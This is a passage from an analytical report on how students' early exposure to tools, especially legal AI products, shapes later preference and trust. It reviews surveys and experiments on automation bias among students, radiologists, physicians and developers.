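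*Factors influencing prosthesis selection and variation* (Farrell, Kilkenny and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 101 Irish orthopaedic surgeons in which familiarity with an implant was the second most important reason for choosing it. Familiarity scored 5.96, just behind the implant's quality (6.03) and ahead of how often patients needed a repeat operation (5.62). Half of the registrars, most of them still in training, never looked at the national results on implant performance, compared with a fifth of consultants.

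Plastic surgeons gave a different account in *Decision making in breast implant selection for breast reconstruction*. Most said habit was unimportant in their choice of implant, and 90% said study outcomes influenced it. But people aren't always good judges of what influences their choices, as Murray's experiment suggested. All three studies questioned surgeons only once, so none can show how many changed implants after training.

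### Westlaw and Lexis after law school

The legal surveys also record preferences at one moment. In 2008, J. Paul Lomio and Erika Wayne, the Stanford librarians whose student worried about learning only Westlaw, asked other law librarians which services they had and favored. Kamin-Meyer reported that 70% of the 723 who completed the survey would choose Westlaw if their library could have only one service. According to WisBlawg's *Survey Finds that Most Law Librarians Prefer Westlaw to LexisNexis* (2008), the librarians were also thinking about their budgets and wanted to know which database a library could cancel and what would happen if it did.

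Lomio had expected librarians to see the two services as interchangeable. He later offered an explanation in Stanford Law School's *Thomson Reuters’ Brain*: "People believe in them more because they've been around so long." If he was right, some librarians trusted Westlaw because of its age, which is a poor guide to the accuracy of a new AI feature. But Lomio had advised Westlaw, and the survey didn't test either service's accuracy.

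Kamin-Meyer also interviewed people about which legal research services they had used over the years. Mark Baller preferred Lexis as a Stanford student because he thought its citation checker was far better. At his firm he used Westlaw, because "that's what's provided to me". John Brown, who practiced alone and could choose for himself, had once liked Lexis better but now used only Westlaw, which he found easier to navigate. Michael Daw, a library director, learned Lexis first, in 1993, and by 2008 chose between the two depending on what he was looking for. These are only three people, but none had simply stayed with an early favorite.

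Students' preferences have changed as well. At Stanford in 2008, 180 of about 550 students answered a library survey and ranked Westlaw first, Google second and Lexis third. By 2019, Lexis narrowly led in the national poll that LexisNexis commissioned. Dewey B Strategic's *Lexis Releases Next Gen Legal Tech Study* (2019) pointed out that the company had not published the questionnaire and that some of the poll's results referred to law students and others to "new lawyers".

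LexisNexis repeated the confusion three years later. The headline finding of its *Next-Gen Lawyers Choose Lexis+* (2022) is that three in five "new lawyers" prefer Lexis+, but the respondents were all law students. The company invited about 40,000 students and received 2,030 replies, a response rate of about 5%. Students who already liked Lexis may have been more willing to answer.

LexisNexis drew that sample from its own database of registered IDs, which covers all American law students. It could presumably match some of those IDs to later accounts at law firms and compare graduates who had used Lexis heavily with those who had hardly used it. Even a simple count, limited to firms that subscribe to both services, would be better evidence of lasting preference than another poll of students. LexisNexis is not known to have published such a count.

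*Open Access in a Closed Universe* (Arewa, 2006) describes Lexis and Westlaw as a competitive duopoly, with law schools as an important part of the market for both. Lawyers who keep using these services may do so because they lack alternatives, not out of loyalty. If every student learns both services and nearly every firm buys at least one, almost all lawyers will use something they trained on, whatever they think of it.

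Some lawyers stopped using Westlaw and Lexis for at least part of their work. PLI's *Things Other Than Westlaw*, citing a 2008 survey by the American Bar Association, reported that most lawyers who did research online were using free sources instead. Prism Legal's *Reed Elsevier’s LexisNexis Loses Share to Thomson Reuters Westlaw* reported that, in a 2008 survey of 94 librarians at large firms, Lexis lost three percentage points of research spending to Westlaw in a year, while the two companies' combined share stayed at 54%.

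### The AI products law firms use

For AI, the best recent figures describe firms. The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) surveyed more than 500 of its member firms in 2026, and 94% were using or exploring generative AI. The table gives the share that were using or exploring each product, as reported by Ambrogi (2026), in *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?*

| Product | All firms | Firms with under 50 lawyers | Firms with 700 or more lawyers |
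|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| CoCounsel | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Harvey | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Legora | 16% | 6% | 47% |

A student who learns Harvey for free will probably find it again at a very large firm but not at a small one. Small firms that don't belong to a technology association may be even less likely to have it. Lexis+ AI, which had been in law schools longer than Harvey, was at 26% of firms.

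Copilot more likely leads because many firms already bought Microsoft's office software than because of law schools. Student access can't explain much of Harvey's success either, because its law school program began only in August 2025, and few of the students it reached could have been working at firms by the time of the survey. The figures are more useful as a baseline. If Harvey's share at small firms rises faster over the next few years where many graduates of its partner schools work, free student access may have helped.

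"Using or exploring" also covers everything from testing to full deployment. Firms were often still testing Legora and Claude, among other products, while half of the firms reported that they had fully deployed Westlaw Advantage to their lawyers.

### How R and Python overtook SAS

*Software Licensing in Academic Environments* (2015) gives the usual reason for cheap academic licences, which is that students who learn a program are likely to use it later and buy copies. It offers no data to support this. No known study follows students with free Autodesk or MATLAB licences into their jobs.

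Statistical software seems to be a counterexample. Universities have long licensed the commercial packages SAS and SPSS for teaching and research, yet many data analysts now prefer R and Python, which are free for everyone. The recruitment firm Burtch Works asks analysts each year whether they prefer SAS, R or Python. Python's share rose from 20% in 2016 to 47% in 2020, according to the firm's *2020 SAS, R, or Python Survey Results* (2020). By 2019, SAS had fallen to third place, with 29%.

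The same survey contains some of the best evidence for lasting preferences. In 2020, support for Python was very high among people with up to five years' experience, while support for SAS was highest among those with more than 20. One would expect this pattern if people mostly keep the tools they learn first. Burtch Works had already linked junior analysts' preferences to universities' decisions to teach R and Python.

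The survey compares people with different levels of experience in the same year and doesn't follow anyone over time, so other explanations are possible. Senior analysts may work for older companies with a lot of SAS code, or they may manage people and have less need to learn a new language.

The speed of the change suggests that many experienced analysts switched to Python. If new arrivals alone had raised its share from 20% to 47% in four years, they would have had to replace about a third of the respondents and all prefer Python. But only 48% of junior analysts preferred it in 2018, according to BigDATAwire (2018). Burtch Works (2018) also reported that Python was gaining among people with 16 or more years' experience. The calculation assumes the survey reached similar kinds of people each year, which is uncertain for a recruiter's contacts.

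The shift has also been less complete than the recruiter's figures suggest. Muenchen's *The Popularity of Data Science Software* counted the scholarly articles that used each package. SPSS peaked in 2009 and then declined sharply, but in 2022 it still appeared in more articles than any other package, and R appeared in about two-thirds as many. R was losing ground too, perhaps to Python.

Medical researchers have been especially slow to leave SPSS. Forero and Nieminen (2026), in *Using LLM-generated tools to extract information about reporting statistical software*, examined 1,740 health and biomedical articles from 2021 and 2023. SPSS appeared in 37.1%, R in 14.6%, Stata in 12.5% and SAS in 7.6%. *Statistical Use in Clinical Studies* found SPSS in 33.6%, SAS in 46.8% and R in 5.0% of clinical articles from 2010. The two samples cover different kinds of articles, which may partly explain the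 apparent drop in SAS use.

In October 2022, however, Muenchen found only 146 job advertisements for statisticians that mentioned SPSS, compared with 1,040 that mentioned SAS and 1,012 that mentioned R. A researcher who learns SPSS at a university and stays at one can keep using it because the institution pays for the licence, but one who leaves for industry will often need different software. Continued access explains this difference at least as well as habit does.

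R and Python therefore disprove only the strong claim that a company can secure a market by getting its product into universities. They are compatible with the weaker claim that learning a tool at university makes people more likely to use it later, since universities taught R and Python too, and students could keep using both for free after graduation. The same is true of OpenEvidence in medicine, but not of Harvey.

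### Switching between AI models

People who use general AI chatbots usually use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users in late 2025, recruiting them mainly through Reddit and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which models they used, 82.4% used at least two and 52.9% at least three. *LLMartini* (2025) found that 93% of its 383 users, whose average age was 24, used two or more. Both samples consisted of keen users, and neither study followed them over time.

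People who use several models can still have a favorite. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a diary study of 10 people, found that users had a primary model and secondary ones, and that the order changed with the context. A lawyer might likewise do research with the tool she learned as a student and draft with another. A survey would count her as loyal if it asked only whether she still used the first tool, but as a switcher if it asked whether she had adopted a second.

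Awan and colleagues also asked whether each tool was the first AI tool the person had used. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated their satisfaction at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 for those who had used another AI tool first. The researchers attribute the gap to anchoring, in which the first experience sets the standard for later ones.

The gap could also exist because some people who started with ChatGPT disliked it, stopped using it, and so are missing from the ratings. In the survey, 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main tool came from ChatGPT, as did 18 of the 21 who had switched to Gemini. People who began with another tool might use ChatGPT only because an employer provides it. In any case, the survey measured satisfaction rather than trust.

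The researchers call switching costs negligible because a user can open another browser tab. But they didn't measure these costs, and people's answers about prices suggest some attachment to ChatGPT. Of the 69 people who paid for it, 44% said they would keep their plan if the price rose by 25%, and only 20% said they would switch to a competitor. The rest said they would downgrade or give up AI tools.

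Usage records are better evidence than answers to hypothetical questions. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection. A customer can switch models by editing a single string of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). If only skill and paperwork kept people loyal, hardly anyone on OpenRouter would stay with a model once a better one appeared.

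*State of AI* (2026) followed groups of accounts that had started using a model in the same month and found that most groups shrank quickly. Exceptions included the groups that started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, which kept about 40% of their users in the fifth month. The study attributes this to the models being the first to solve a problem those users had, after which the users built their systems around them. If that is right, switching would mean rebuilding those systems, but the users had built them because the model suited their work.

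*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) also used OpenRouter data and found that experienced accounts were more likely than newer ones to stay with a model over the 12 weeks after trying it. Habituation to a first model doesn't explain this, because these accounts already had experience when they tried the model. They may have been better at picking models that suited them, or less inclined to try one just out of curiosity.

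Unlike the chatbot surveys, each study follows the same accounts over time, but for months rather than years. An account may also belong to a company whose software sends thousands of requests a day. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. Harvey also uses several models, but a lawyer can't leave Harvey by editing a line of text, as a developer can when switching models on OpenRouter.

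### Who chooses the tool

The main objection to the claim is that graduates rarely choose their tools. Baller liked Lexis but used Westlaw. One respondent to Burtch Works' survey had been "a SAS guy my entire career", until the employer dropped it. Firms can also have rules about which research services to use. In 2010, Laura Justiss surveyed law firm librarians about policies that suggested or required particular services (*A Survey of Electronic Research Alternatives to LexisNexis and Westlaw*, described in Price, 2011).

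Evans, who graduated from law school in 2007, collected LexisNexis points as a student and enjoyed spending them. He doubted that he would ever have had a say in which of the two services a firm chose, or that gift cards would have swayed him if he had. After graduating, he worked in a small firm, in local government and on his own, and used neither service. One boss preferred books, and as a solo lawyer he couldn't afford a subscription.

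Surgeons are in a different position. Of the Irish consultants who answered the question, 83% had full control over their choice of implant in public hospitals and 98% had it in private ones. Only 14% of registrars in public hospitals had the same control. A preference formed in training would therefore have little visible effect until the surgeon became a consultant years later. The same could happen in law. An associate who has no say today may be a partner deciding on a contract in ten years, so surveys of new associates would miss the effect.

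Some employers pay attention to which tools their staff prefer. Burtch Works' *2019 SAS, R, or Python Survey Update* (2019) argued that the choice of tools can be crucial for financial companies that want to hire good analysts, especially those early in their careers. In that sector, Python's share rose from 19% in 2017 to 41% in 2019, while more companies began to support or at least allow open-source tools. These figures fit the argument, but they would look the same if companies had changed tools first and their analysts had followed. Burtch Works also earns money from recruitment, so it has a reason to stress what candidates want.

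LexisNexis makes a similar argument to law firms in *Future of Law Firm Technology*, writing that young lawyers' product preferences "set the stage for the law firm of tomorrow" and citing its own survey of students. Student preferences can therefore become part of a sales pitch, but this isn't evidence that any firm bought Lexis because of them.

Graduates' early use of a tool should have the most influence on firms buying their first AI platform, and less once most firms have one. As a rough illustration, suppose a firm has 90 lawyers who know Legora and hires 10 graduates who know Harvey, and each lawyer needs two hours to learn the other product. Keeping Legora would require 20 hours of learning and switching to Harvey would require 180, so the graduates' experience is no reason to switch. If nobody else at the firm has used either product, choosing Harvey saves the 20 hours the graduates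 would need to learn Legora, which might settle the choice if the products are otherwise similar.

Librarians may have more influence than associates over database purchases. Evans was training to be a law librarian when he wrote about the gift cards, and he expected to have more say over purchases than most law students would. His library school's Lexis subscription left out much of what he needed. He planned to recommend the database he was most comfortable with, which he thought was unlikely to be Lexis. The points he earned as a law student had not made him favor Lexis, but he still expected familiarity to guide his advice.

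Staff can also use tools their employer hasn't bought, especially general chatbots, which anyone can open on a phone. Firms in the ILTA survey ranked user behavior as their biggest security challenge and generative AI second. This ranking is consistent with lawyers using unapproved tools, but it doesn't show how many do.

In law, the evidence so far suggests that the employer's choice of tool usually outweighs a graduate's preference, at least for the first few years. It has less effect on how the graduate uses the tool. Deane Law Library's *Legal Research and New Attorneys Survey* (2013) describes a 2013 survey of 190 new lawyers, most of whom spent more than 30% of their time on legal research. According to LexisNexis (2013), 56% said that their first employer expected strong research skills but provided no formal training. Only 29% had received formal training, and in small firms only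 12%. The survey predates generative AI, and firms may train people more carefully now. Where they don't, a new associate may get an unfamiliar tool on the first day and check its answers in whatever way law school taught.

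## How trust in an AI tool changes with use

A student who uses a legal AI tool free for three years might learn where it goes wrong, and would then graduate as a safer user than a beginner. But the student might just get comfortable with the tool and bring untested trust into client work. The outcome depends largely on feedback, meaning any information that shows users whether an answer they accepted was right.

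### What users see of a tool's mistakes

The tool in the earlier example gets 80 of 100 research questions right. Of the 20 wrong answers, 5 look odd and 15 look as plausible as the right ones. Four students use the tool, and each assumes an answer is right unless they have found a mistake in it.

| What the student checks | Answers checked | Mistakes found | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
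| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Answers that look odd | 5 | 5 | 95% |
| One answer in ten, at random | 10 | 2 on average | 98% |
| Every answer | 100 | 20 | 80% |

A student who never checks an AI tool's answers may trust it more after every question without learning anything about its accuracy. A student who checks only the answers that look odd may be in more danger. Suppose this student checks five answers and all five are wrong. The student then has reason to feel good at spotting mistakes, even if those five were only a quarter of the mistakes the tool made.

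The student who checks at random could get a fair estimate of the tool's accuracy by counting only the ten checked answers, of which about eight were right. But ten checks are too few for a precise estimate. A tool that is right 95% of the time would get two or more of the ten wrong about 9% of the time.

In some work, users get feedback without any effort. A programmer sees right away when code crashes, but when a lawyer cites a case for something it didn't decide, opposing counsel may point out the error or nobody may notice. Law students, unlike practicing lawyers, get grades, but a grade on a memo three weeks later rarely shows which sentence of an AI summary was wrong.

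### An advisor that is always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested trust in AI with and without feedback. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 tricky questions, half of them about physics, and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student's group, this was the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the student's answer.

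These students learned the right answer after each conversation. In a second experiment, another 128 students did the same task without learning the answers. The table gives the share who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
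| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the advisor's record didn't affect whether students followed it, even though they had some sense of its quality. When asked to rate how often it had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right advisor 3.0 on average and the always-wrong one 4.0. A questionnaire alone would therefore have made them look better calibrated than they were.

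The rates are high partly because the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. A third experiment, with 420 students, instead ended with a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the AI advisor argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and got feedback, 67% gave in to an advisor that had always been right before, and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

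The 67% is worrying for a different reason than the 48%. Those students had good evidence that the advisor was reliable, and its advice then led most of them to abandon a correct answer. Feedback can teach people how accurate a tool usually is without helping them recognize when it is wrong. Carla had the same problem in the earlier example of a tool that is right 80% of the time.

In this experiment, the AI changed 42% of answers among students who talked to it, but only 17% among those who saw just a one-line recommendation. Older experiments in which a computer displays a single suggestion may therefore understate how often people follow a chatbot that can argue for its answers.

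### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that students' trust in the advisor tended to start high and fall when feedback exposed mistakes. They had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the advisor once it had proved itself. Without feedback, students followed the advisor about as often in the fourth conversation as in the first. In a fourth experiment, students followed AI advisors 83% of the time and human advisors 65% of the time.

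This counts against the claim that free access creates misplaced trust. If people trust a chatbot from the start, and using it without feedback barely changes that trust, lawyers who start late may be just as likely to trust it too much as those who had it free as students. Free access would then matter mainly because it gives students chances to discover the tool's mistakes. A school that regularly showed students where the tool had failed could produce more careful users than a school with no AI.

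The experiments can't rule out slower changes over years. The students had five conversations, averaging 1.2 minutes each in the first experiment, with an advisor instructed to persuade them. The researchers also told them not to look anything up while answering the questions. In practice, lawyers can look up the case, and no AI product on sale is wrong every time.

People can also learn about a tool without being told the right answers, by noticing how often it agrees with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the user is right with probability u and the tool is right, independently, with probability a. They will agree with probability

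ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate tool on 82% of questions, and with a 60% accurate tool on only 58%. That difference is easy to notice. A novice who is right 60% of the time will agree with the same tools on 58% and 52% of questions, and would need hundreds of questions to tell them apart. Someone who is guessing will agree with a tool 50% of the time, however accurate it is.

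Jones and colleagues deliberately blocked this route. Each student had been wrong about exactly half of the first four questions, and the advisor agreed with the student on half. Their result therefore probably understates how much a knowledgeable user can learn. Even so, their students resisted some false claims. In the first conversation, which was always about something the students felt sure of, an advisor that disagreed with them persuaded 84% when it argued for the truth and 57% when it didn't.

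### First impressions

The formula suggests that experts should react to a tool's mistakes while novices barely notice them. Nourani, King and Ragan found this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), using a simulated AI that named insects, spiders and their relatives. Participants looked at 40 photographs, each with a name and a highlighted area that supposedly explained the name. Twenty-one of the names were wrong. Participants saw either all the correct names first or all the wrong ones first, and rated their trust after every five photographs.

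Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. Among these 55, those who saw the system's correct names before its mistakes trusted it highly at first, then less as the mistakes appeared. Those who saw the mistakes first trusted it little at the start, and their trust mostly stayed low even though the system then got everything right. One of them noticed the improvement but thought the earlier errors "too scandalous" to forgive.

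The novices trusted the system in either order and overestimated its accuracy, though it was wrong more often than right. Most were computing students, so they may have differed from the entomologists in their attitude to software as well as their knowledge of insects.

First-year law students are closer to the novices in Nourani and colleagues' study, since they can't yet tell a good case summary from a bad one. A vendor with a mediocre tool might therefore lose less goodwill by introducing it to students than to partners, who would notice its mistakes in the first week and perhaps never use it again. With a good tool, the risk is that an expert happens to see its errors first. The entomologists in the study who saw errors early later underrated what the system could do, which is also poor calibration.

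In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Kahr and colleagues asked participants to estimate the jail time in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI model that was either accurate or inaccurate. Participants trusted the accurate model more. Over the 20 cases, their stated trust in it rose, and they continued to follow its advice at least as closely.

In a later paper, Kahr and colleagues found that people who had trusted the AI in earlier cases tended to trust and follow it in later ones, and those who had followed it earlier tended to trust it later. A second run of the experiment gave similar results. Trust and reliance may have reinforced each other, as the claim about early use would suggest, but some people may also have been more trusting than others in all 20 cases. Either way, participants trusted the accurate model more than the inaccurate one, so they were partly responding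 to the model's quality.

### When feedback misleads

Feedback works best when it is quick and clear, but much of the feedback professionals get is slow and unclear. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants first gave a probability on their own, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise theirs. Some got an explanation of how the AI reached its prediction, and some learned the real outcome after judging each couple.

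The researchers measured trust by how far people moved toward the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 55% has given that estimate a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means copying it.

Learning the outcomes raised people's trust more, and more reliably, than explanations did, but their predictions improved only slightly. Some people moved past the AI's estimate (a weight above 1), while others moved away from it (a weight below zero). People who followed the AI on one couple and then learned that their own first guess had been closer trusted the AI much less on the next couple.

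People understandably judge an AI by how things turn out, but this is often a mistake. If an AI gives a couple a 30% chance of wanting a second date and they do want one, it wasn't necessarily wrong, because that should happen three times in ten. Lawyers face the same difficulty when a client loses after sound research, or wins despite a bad citation that nobody noticed. They would learn more from reading the cited case than from the result.

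Experiments also tend to give users more feedback than most lawyers or doctors get at work. In *Adjust for Trust*, for example, users learned after every problem whether they and the AI had been right, and then rated their trust from 0 to 10.

Students also learn about tools from one another. In *How trust networks shape students' opinions*, Bu, Melatos and Evans (2025) simulated a class in which some students hand all their assignments to an AI, see the scores, and share their opinion of it with the rest. When all the students trusted one another, they all eventually worked out how good the AI was, including those who never used it. But a single student who stubbornly held a wrong opinion was enough to keep the others wavering indefinitely.

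The model leaves out the fact that real students can stop listening to a classmate who is obviously mistaken. Still, it suggests that a vendor's student representative who praises the product whatever happens could slow the rest of the class in learning from their own results. No known study has tested for this effect in a real law school.

### Professionals who get wrong advice

Professionals should catch more mistakes than psychology students because they know more. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a mammogram experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists read 40 sets of images, each with a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

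| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

New and very experienced radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI was right. A hospital that judged new radiologists by their results with a good tool would therefore have had little warning of how they would do when it failed. Experience helped a great deal when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

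People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate regardless of the label. A junior doctor who never uses AI can pick up the same mistakes from a confident colleague, so AI isn't always the cause of errors people make while using it.

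Doctors who have had some training in AI can still trust it too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

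Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was larger for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first, at 18.3 points. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the three cases without errors, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on the other three would have been about 28 points.

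About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average may understate the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice. The trial had no group without training, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, and physicians with the flawed advice may still have done better than they would have alone.

### Checking that doesn't help

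The obvious way to guard against an AI's mistakes is to check its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with its citations. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

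Physicians were much more likely to accept the AI's answer when they thought a source supported it. When the AI was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched to the AI's answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0% of the time if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did.

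This is a safety risk, as Chanda and colleagues say, but the physicians weren't being foolish. The table covers the 144 decisions in which a physician saw a supporting source and either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| | Decisions | Physician ended up right | Physician ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first | 121 | 93 | 28 |
| AI wrong, physician right at first | 23 | 8 | 15 |
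| Total | 144 | 101 | 43 |

The physicians would have been right in 121 of the 144, rather than 101, if they had always adopted the AI's answer. They lost more accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers than by giving up right ones. A source that seems to support an answer is good evidence on average, so it is persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

The physicians also judged for themselves which answers had convincing sources, rather than the researchers assigning this at random. A physician already inclined to accept an answer may find its sources more convincing. The alarming figure of 8 in 23 also comes from very few decisions.

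If a source appears to support a wrong answer, reading it wouldn't have revealed the error, so accepting the answer isn't over-reliance as defined here. The physician would have needed to know something the source left out. Only 3 of the 46 physicians were residents, too few to show whether trainees would have been fooled more often.

### Knowing enough to check

Free access could weaken the knowledge people need to catch an AI tool's mistakes, which would do harm even if their trust didn't rise. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 Python problems with chatbot advice that was deliberately wrong on six of them. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice (r = 0.37). Students' self-rated knowledge of AI was not significantly related to how often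 they followed the bad advice.

Students who followed more of the bad advice trusted the chatbot more afterwards (r = 0.44), although they hadn't trusted AI significantly more beforehand. Pitts and colleagues suggest a loop in which each accepted suggestion raises trust and makes the student less careful with the next. This is possible, but the study measured trust in the chatbot only once, at the end. A simpler explanation is that students who didn't notice the mistakes had no reason to trust the chatbot less, like the student in the first table who checks nothing.

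Two other studies suggest that using AI can affect the skills themselves. In a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths less often after their clinics had begun to use it than before. In a 2026 experiment by Anthropic, developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant understood it less well afterwards than those who learned it without one. Neither study tested whether people accepted more wrong output from an AI. Because the colonoscopy study compared different periods, other changes in the clinics could have affected its result.

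The doctors seem to have lost some of a skill they already had, which practice without AI might restore, whereas the developers never fully acquired theirs. A law student who has always had cases summarized by an AI may be like the developers, and would find it hard to notice that a summary had left out a crucial sentence.

People who learned their work before AI can at least compare working with it to working without it. Gautam and Choi (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud as they explored scientific literature with AI tools. Their trust eroded easily, the reverse of what Jones and colleagues saw in students without feedback. Many had begun their doctorates before AI tools were widely available and already knew how to search the literature without them. Even they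 had trouble deciding what to check, because the AI sounded equally confident about everything.

### Surveys of heavy and light users

In surveys of working professionals, people who use AI more tend to trust it more. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 software developers in August and September 2026 about coding agents, which are AI tools that write and change code with some independence. A combined measure of how long developers had used AI and how often they used agents had a correlation of 0.58 with an index of trust, so differences in use accounted for about a third of the variation in the index.

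However, the index measures more than trust. It averages responses to four statements, on whether AI makes the developer more productive, whether it is overhyped, whether the developer hands over more work with experience, and whether "for many tasks, I trust my AI tools more than I trust myself." Developers who find a tool useful will use it more, so some of the correlation between the index and use reflects usefulness rather than trust. Ververs and colleagues found that agreement with the last statement, taken alone, also rose with use. Among developers who used agents, 36% agreed with it and 47% disagreed.

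Worry about relying on AI too much did not change with use. Of the agent users, 58% were concerned about it and 30% weren't. Heavy use might reduce the worry by making people complacent or increase it by teaching them about mistakes, and the two effects could cancel out. Ververs and colleagues suspect that the answers reflect different views of where the profession is heading. If so, the answers are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviews code.

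The survey questioned each developer once, so it can't show whether using AI raises trust or trust leads people to use AI more. Suppose 60 of 100 developers trust coding agents, 40 don't, and nobody changes their mind. If 50 of the trusting developers and 10 of the doubters become heavy users, then 83% of the heavy users trust agents, compared with 25% of the light users, even though use has had no effect on anyone's trust.

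The type of work could also explain both use and trust. A developer who builds ordinary websites may get better results from an agent than one who maintains an old banking system, and so have good reason to use and trust it more. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same developers before and after they got access, and ideally randomly choose who got it first. The sample is also limited because Ververs and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn groups and personal contacts, and 63% of those who named their country worked in Germany.

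Trust doesn't rise with use in every survey. Hernandez, Canlas and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Usefulness, and Dependency on AI in Programming*, sorted 508 first-year programming students in the Philippines into four groups.

| Average hours of AI use per week | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| 3.25 | 3.21 |
| 11.36 | 3.43 |
| 24.67 | 3.25 |
| 48.5 | 2.95 |

The heaviest users reported the least trust, but that group seems to have been tiny. Its average age of 18.25 and standard deviation of 0.5 match a group of three students aged 18 and one aged 19. Trust hardly varied across the other three groups. Beginners who use AI because they are stuck may not think highly of it, whereas professional developers who dislike an agent can often do the work themselves.

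### When more trust is right

Trust that rises with use is a problem only if it exceeds what the tool's accuracy justifies, and AI tools have been getting more accurate. Ververs and colleagues note that coding agents became much more reliable in November 2025. A developer who had used them since early that year and trusted them more by the following summer may have been responding to that improvement.

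Suppose a tool was right 70% of the time when a student first used it and is right 90% of the time two years later. If her trust has risen from 70% to 85%, it has grown a lot but is still slightly too low. A classmate whose trust stayed at 70% because of an embarrassing mistake in the first year now trusts the tool far too little. Early use can leave people with too little trust as well as too much, particularly if they don't test new versions.

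With a very accurate tool, heavy reliance may do little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI for reading lung tissue samples. The AI was wrong in 120 (2.3%) of the 5,264 readings that pathologists made with its help. Pathologists became less accurate by adopting its mistake in 12 readings (0.2%), and improvements in accuracy were more common than losses.

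But accuracy at that level also makes the remaining mistakes harder to learn from. If an AI was wrong 2.3% of the time and a pathologist independently checked one reading in ten, the pathologist would find a mistake about once every 435 readings. With ordinary use, the pathologist would get little practice at recognizing errors and little warning if a new version or a different kind of sample made them more common.

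## Where professionals' trust exceeded the tools' accuracy

A pathologist can reasonably rely heavily on an AI that is wrong in 2.3% of readings, but lawyers who adopted the first AI research tools had less reason to rely on theirs. An independent audit measured how often those tools were wrong, and court records show some of the mistakes that users missed. Neither source includes the mistakes that lawyers caught, so nobody can calculate what share they missed.

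### The 2024 audit of Lexis and Westlaw

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three AI research tools with 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the ones that produced the worst answers. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice books, 70 concerned law that differs between courts or has changed, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a mistake about the law. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

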